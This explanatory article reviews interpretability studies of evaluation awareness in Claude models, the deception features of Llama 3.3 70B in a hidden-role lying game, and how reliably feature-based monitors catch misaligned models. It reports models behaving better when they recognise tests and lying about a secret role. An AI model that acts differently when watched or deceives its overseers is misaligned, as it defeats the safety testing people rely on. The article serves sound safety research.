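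If evaluation awareness affects behaviour without steering, the features' natural activations should help predict when the model misbehaves. Anthropic tested this on an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognised too many of the tests. The researchers sampled ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots and used the four features to classify the 1,000 transcripts. Among transcripts that didn't mention testing, the features separated good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. They did even worse when the researchers measured them on the prompts alone. Ten responses to the same prompt then share the same activations, so the 1,000 samples contain only 100 different values for each feature. The earlier version misbehaved more under steering than the final one, so results from one don't necessarily apply to the other.

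For later audits, Anthropic developed a tool that doesn't depend on choosing features from a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to check, among other things, whether the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody can check directly what a model believes, so the researchers tested whether the descriptions changed as expected. Signs of this belief were more common on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less common after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

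Plain-language descriptions are easier to read than lists of features, but some contain false details about the text the model has just read, such as a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirm them by other means. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. With this tool, analysts don't have to search a dictionary of features, but they still decide which tokens to read and which themes to take seriously.

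### Deception, consciousness and a game of slugs

Two research groups used SAE features from the company Goodfire and reached apparently opposite conclusions about the deception features of Llama 3.3 70B.

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told the model to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious. They steered with features whose labels mention deception or role-play, combining two to four at random in each trial of the main experiment. The model answered yes in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the features, and in 16% of 50 when they amplified them. They argue that if suppressing deception makes a model claim experience, its usual denials may be a performance, rather than its claims.

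The difference is about eight standard errors, so chance can't explain it, even after correcting for testing every feature in the dictionary. Comparing suppression with amplification also cancels any disruption that is the same in both directions. But steering along a random direction can also make "yes" more likely one way and less likely the other. Berg and colleagues report controls that change the prompt, but no tests with random features.

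With three other opening prompts, one of them about the Roman Empire, the model never claimed experience in 20 trials per condition, whichever way the researchers steered. They conclude that the effect is specific to prompts about self-reference. The control is weaker than it looks, because steering that changes the answer when the model is undecided may have no visible effect when the model is nearly certain. With the self-reference prompt, the change from 16% to 96% multiplies the odds of "yes" by 126. If the chance of a yes after the Roman Empire prompt were 1 in 10,000 under amplification, the same multiplication would raise it only to about 1.2%, and 20 trials would still have a 78% chance of producing no yes.

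Berg and colleagues also applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model answered 44% truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. This supports a connection with honesty, but false answers can come from confusion as well as deceit. Comparisons with the unsteered model and with steering on random features would help to separate the two. The model that judged the answers received each question and reply but no reference answer.

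DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested deception features on a case where the model lied. They adapted a party game in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected. The model read a scripted transcript in which it was the leader, and had to answer when other players demanded to know which side it was on. In the steering tests, the teams were called snails and slugs to keep politics out. Llama 3.3 70B was secretly the leader of the slugs and lied that it was a snail.

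The researchers tried more than 100 hand-picked features at both ends of the available range. No deception feature stopped the lie when turned all the way down. A feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering itself worked. An appendix lists a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented lying but badly damaged the text. Amplifying a feature for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions.

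| | Berg and colleagues | DeLeeuw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Saying yes to a question about consciousness | Lying about a secret role in a game |
| Features | Six shown singly, and random sets of two to four | More than 100, mostly tested singly |
| Steering values | −0.6 to 0.6 | −1 and 1 |
| Trials | 10 per setting for single features, 50 per condition for sets | Few, with no count for each feature |
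| Main controls | Other prompts and topics | The unsteered game and a banana feature |
| Result | 96% yes when suppressed, 16% when amplified | Lying continued |

Both groups steered with a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". In the consciousness experiment, suppressing it reliably led the model to answer yes. In the game, the model lied at both extremes of steering strength.

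Both results can be true. A deception feature may respond to stories and instructions about deceit without contributing to the model's own lies. In that case, its effect on answers about consciousness reveals little about whether those answers are honest.

Another possibility is that the features affect lying, but too weakly to overcome the pressure of a prompt that tells the model to play ruthlessly to win. If the model lies in 99.9% of games, dividing the odds of lying by 126 would lower the rate only to 89%, and a few trials per feature would probably miss the change. If it lies in 99%, the same division would lower the rate to 44%, which the researchers would probably have noticed with at least some of the features. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are small and that the features that broke the game may also have been involved in lying.

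A fairer comparison would use the same features at the same strengths on both tasks, with a version of the game in which the unsteered model lies about half the time. It would also include an equal number of random features, and statements whose truth is known. Nobody can check whether "I am conscious" is true when a model says it, so that statement alone can't show whether a feature controls honesty.

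### Warnings and reassurances

The same evidence can be strong enough to justify an investigation but too weak to justify releasing a model. One reproducible example can be enough to confirm a suspected problem, while the claim that a model has no serious problems depends on how many the method would have missed.

Suppose releasing a model with a hidden problem is 100 times as bad as having to do a deeper investigation. The investigation is worthwhile if the chance of a problem is above 1%. Suppose also that a monitor based on one feature flags 80% of models with the problem and 5% of models without it.

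| Situation | Chance of a problem before | Result | Chance of a problem after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular reason for concern | 0.5% | Alarm | 7% |
| Some reason for concern | 10% | No alarm | 2.3% |

In the first case, about 13 in 14 alarms are false, but each is still worth investigating. In the second, the monitor has lowered the risk, but it would have to catch more than 91% of problems before the investigation could be skipped.

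To warn of a problem, researchers can use a lenient cut-off and check the candidates on new prompts afterwards, as long as false alarms don't become so common that people ignore them. To offer reassurance, they need to know what share of real problems the monitor catches. Selection makes that share look too high, because researchers choose features that catch the cases they already know about.

OpenAI's toxic persona feature works well as a warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data, the feature's activation rose substantially with as little as 5% bad data, while the score on the 44 prompts was still zero. The feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. But nine of the misaligned models had been used to select the feature, unlike another eight, which were trained on subtly wrong advice. By the same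 calculation as for retrained SAEs, catching all eight would show only that a monitor catches at least 69% of such models. That figure would apply only to misalignment caused by bad advice.

The feature was also mostly inactive in some models that scored as misaligned after fine-tuning on human-written data. Their answers were often close to incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think the cause was different. Whatever the cause, a developer relying on the feature would have had no warning. The team describes its task as relatively easy, because it knew what misbehaviour to look for and had prompts that elicit it.

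Labels can also be falsely reassuring. Besides their Llama experiments, DeLeeuw and colleagues used a public SAE to examine a Gemma model while the model lied in their game. Most of the features they had expected to respond, including one for "deception and betrayal", stayed inactive. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active, so a monitor built on the obvious labels would have missed most of these lies.

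Anthropic draws both a warning and a reassurance from its steering experiments. The warning is that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests. Steering with the selected features caused a few bad actions that steering with random features didn't, which is reasonable evidence for this. The reassurance is that even the steered model behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4. That is reassuring only if steering removed most of the model's awareness of being tested, including any it didn't mention, and counting its remarks about tests can't show that. Even if the 100 prompts were a random sample of real situations, finding no bad actions would still be compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

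The best way to estimate what a method misses is to plant problems and see how many it finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the written descriptions of activations found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one planted problem, and reassurance would require tests with many different ones.

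The harm from a mistake isn't always so one-sided. Berg and colleagues point out that wrongly treating a model as conscious could mislead users and divert effort from other safety work, while wrongly dismissing real experience could allow suffering on a huge scale. Partly because of the steering results, they advise developers against training models to suppress claims of experience. Using that advice as a reason for more research requires less evidence than using it to change how a widely used model talks about itself.

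Anthropic's researchers present these tools as additions to other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their tool mainly for audits, where it can suggest hypotheses to check. In the system card, Anthropic recommends examining a model's internals as a standard part of safety testing before release. But it warns that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not justify confidence about its behaviour in the real world, so it also wants to observe the model's ordinary behaviour in fully realistic, high-stakes scenarios.
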